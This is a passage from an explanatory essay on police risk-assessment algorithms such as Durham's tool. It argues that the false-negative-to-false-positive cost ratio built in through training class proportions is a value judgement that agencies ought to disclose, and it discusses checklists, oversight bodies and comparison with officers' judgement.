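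*RUDI* (Sayer, Polajnar and Spence, 2025), a guide to developing algorithms for police forces, gives the choice to favour one kind of error as an example of a decision hidden from the public. It cites a 2018 study in which fewer than a quarter of freedom-of-information requests about local authorities' data analytics succeeded. Those who refused requests said disclosure would interfere with police work or harm a company's commercial interests.

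Sayer and colleagues want forces to keep data and model cards, which are standard summaries of a dataset and of how a model was developed. The cards record details such as how the developers split the data and which values they treated as mistakes. Including the class counts before and after sampling would add one line to the cards.

### What the police checklist asks

ALGO-CARE, the checklist that Oswald and colleagues drew up from Durham's experience, covers the policy more directly than any of these laws. A police force using it is meant to consider its justification if a tool takes "a precautionary approach towards false negatives". The force is also meant to consider whether it can justify the percentages of false positives and false negatives, what happens when a forecast is wrong, and whether the tool's specification matches the force's "decision policy".

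A force that answered all these questions properly would have to think about its cost ratio but would not have to state it. Durham could say that overlooking a serious offender is worse than wrongly labelling someone high risk, which is true whether the ratio is two or fifty.

The force also answers the checklist's questions itself. The checklist has a question about how police notify people when a tool informs the way they deal with a suspect, but none about whether they explain the balance of errors. Under "explainable", it calls for information on the decision rules and the impact of each factor on the score, which is the kind of explanation that left out the reason in Dana's case. Oswald and colleagues point out that Durham's model had more than 4.2 million decision points, and that understanding them fully would take a huge amount of time. The cost ratio would be far easier to publish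 and understand.

Eight years later, a group of academics and police representatives who met in Oxford went further in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026). The paper identifies ten ethical challenges from a study of four tools, including Durham's, and describes the weighting of Durham's tool towards cautious errors as a value judgement built into the model. The group argues that developers should make such choices explicit and open to scrutiny, and that oversight bodies should keep reviewing them.

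Some of the group's practical recommendations would still not reveal a policy set through class proportions. Kent and colleagues want decision-makers to have a tool's source code, and want it to be possible to reconstruct which variables produced a decision and how the tool combined them. Dana's score would pass that test, since anyone could reconstruct it from the right-hand column of the table. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that source code is not enough because training data also shape a model, but they discuss the data's influence mainly as a source of social bias.

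They also recommend reporting accuracy at every possible cut-off, such as with an ROC curve, so that police can choose the balance of errors that suits the setting. This shows what other policies would do, as long as the agency also marks the cut-off it uses. The recommendation is hard to combine with prior shifting, which fixes the balance before training. Kent and colleagues say that nobody can settle these trade-offs when designing a tool, because the acceptable balance differs between, for example, offering protection from domestic abuse and holding someone in jail before trial. A force could move the cut-off of a finished model for a new use, but it would need to know what ratio the training data already contained.

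Police have a legitimate reason to keep the list of features confidential, because people who know which facts lead to a high-risk label may hide or manipulate them. That reason hardly applies to the ratio, since knowing that the police count a miss as five times as bad as a false positive doesn't tell anyone how to lower their own score.

### Who should set the ratio?

The people who developed the method for criminal justice assumed that the agency would choose the ratio, as it did in Philadelphia and Durham. This is practical because officials know what happens after a flag and how many people their staff can supervise. They also answer for the results and can revise the ratio when the consequences change. A false positive leads to an offer of help, but a member of the public who hears only that the tool predicts violence may picture a night in a cell.

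Critics of leaving such choices to officials reply that knowing an error's consequences doesn't settle how much they matter, or to whom. A probation department takes the blame for a murder it failed to foresee, while the person it wrongly flags suffers most of the harm from a false positive. Officials therefore have a reason to choose a high ratio even if they are sincere. They may also count only the immediate harm. Kent and colleagues cite emerging evidence that people held before trial are more likely to be convicted, receive harsher sentences and return to the justice system, even after researchers allow for differences between cases.

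On this view, the choice is more like setting a criminal sentence or a tax than tuning a machine. Elected representatives or a public body that hears from the people affected should therefore make it, rather than leaving it to the engineer who writes the program.

A public vote on the ratio soon after a notorious crime might produce a very high one, and few people have a considered view on whether five is better than eight. A council or citizens' panel can instead discuss a specific choice, without having to pick a number. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with risks of 5, 10 and 40 percent, a classifier with a ratio of five flags only the highest-risk group. Flagging the middle group as well would find 30 more positives and wrongly flag 270 more people. The panel can discuss whether that is worthwhile, given what a flag leads to. If it decides that it is, its ratio is at least nine,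 and if not, its ratio is at most nine.

The two positions can be combined. An elected body could approve the tool and a range of acceptable ratios, and officials could then choose a ratio within that range and publish it. The range need not be narrow, since Philadelphia's officials saw little to object to in any ratio between 7 and 12. But if the agency wanted to use the forecasts for another purpose, such as bail, it would need the elected body's approval again. Kent and colleagues don't go as far as proposing a public vote, but they see a growing case for a national body in Britain to evaluate tools independently and set minimum ethical standards.

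### The comparison with human judgement

Defenders of risk tools reply to all these demands that a human decision-maker discloses no ratio at all, and that another officer may apply a different one. Kent and colleagues call human judgement inscrutable, biased and inaccurate, and argue that critics of algorithms often forget it is the alternative. They cite a review of 31 studies in which tools were generally more accurate than unstructured judgement, and conclude that an imperfect tool is often better than none. An undisclosed ratio is not a good reason to replace a tool with an officer who couldn't state one.

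This argument supports using a tool but does little to justify keeping its ratio secret. If tools are better than officers partly because people can inspect them, an agency that withholds the ratio gives up that advantage. Greater accuracy doesn't justify the ratio either, because even a very accurate model can put the boundary in the wrong place for people like Dana.

The tool also applies a single ratio, set by the training prior, to everyone the agency assesses for as long as the model is in use. A harsh officer affects only the people that officer sees, and a colleague or a court may take another view. Someone who disagrees with an officer can ask for reasons and dispute them, but an officer who follows a forecast may not know that the forecast reflects a ratio.

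Human judgement can be made less opaque than the defence assumes. An agency can record its officers' own forecasts, as Durham did, and wait for the outcomes. It can then estimate limits on the officers' ratio with the methods an auditor would use on a classifier, and publish those limits beside the tool's ratio.
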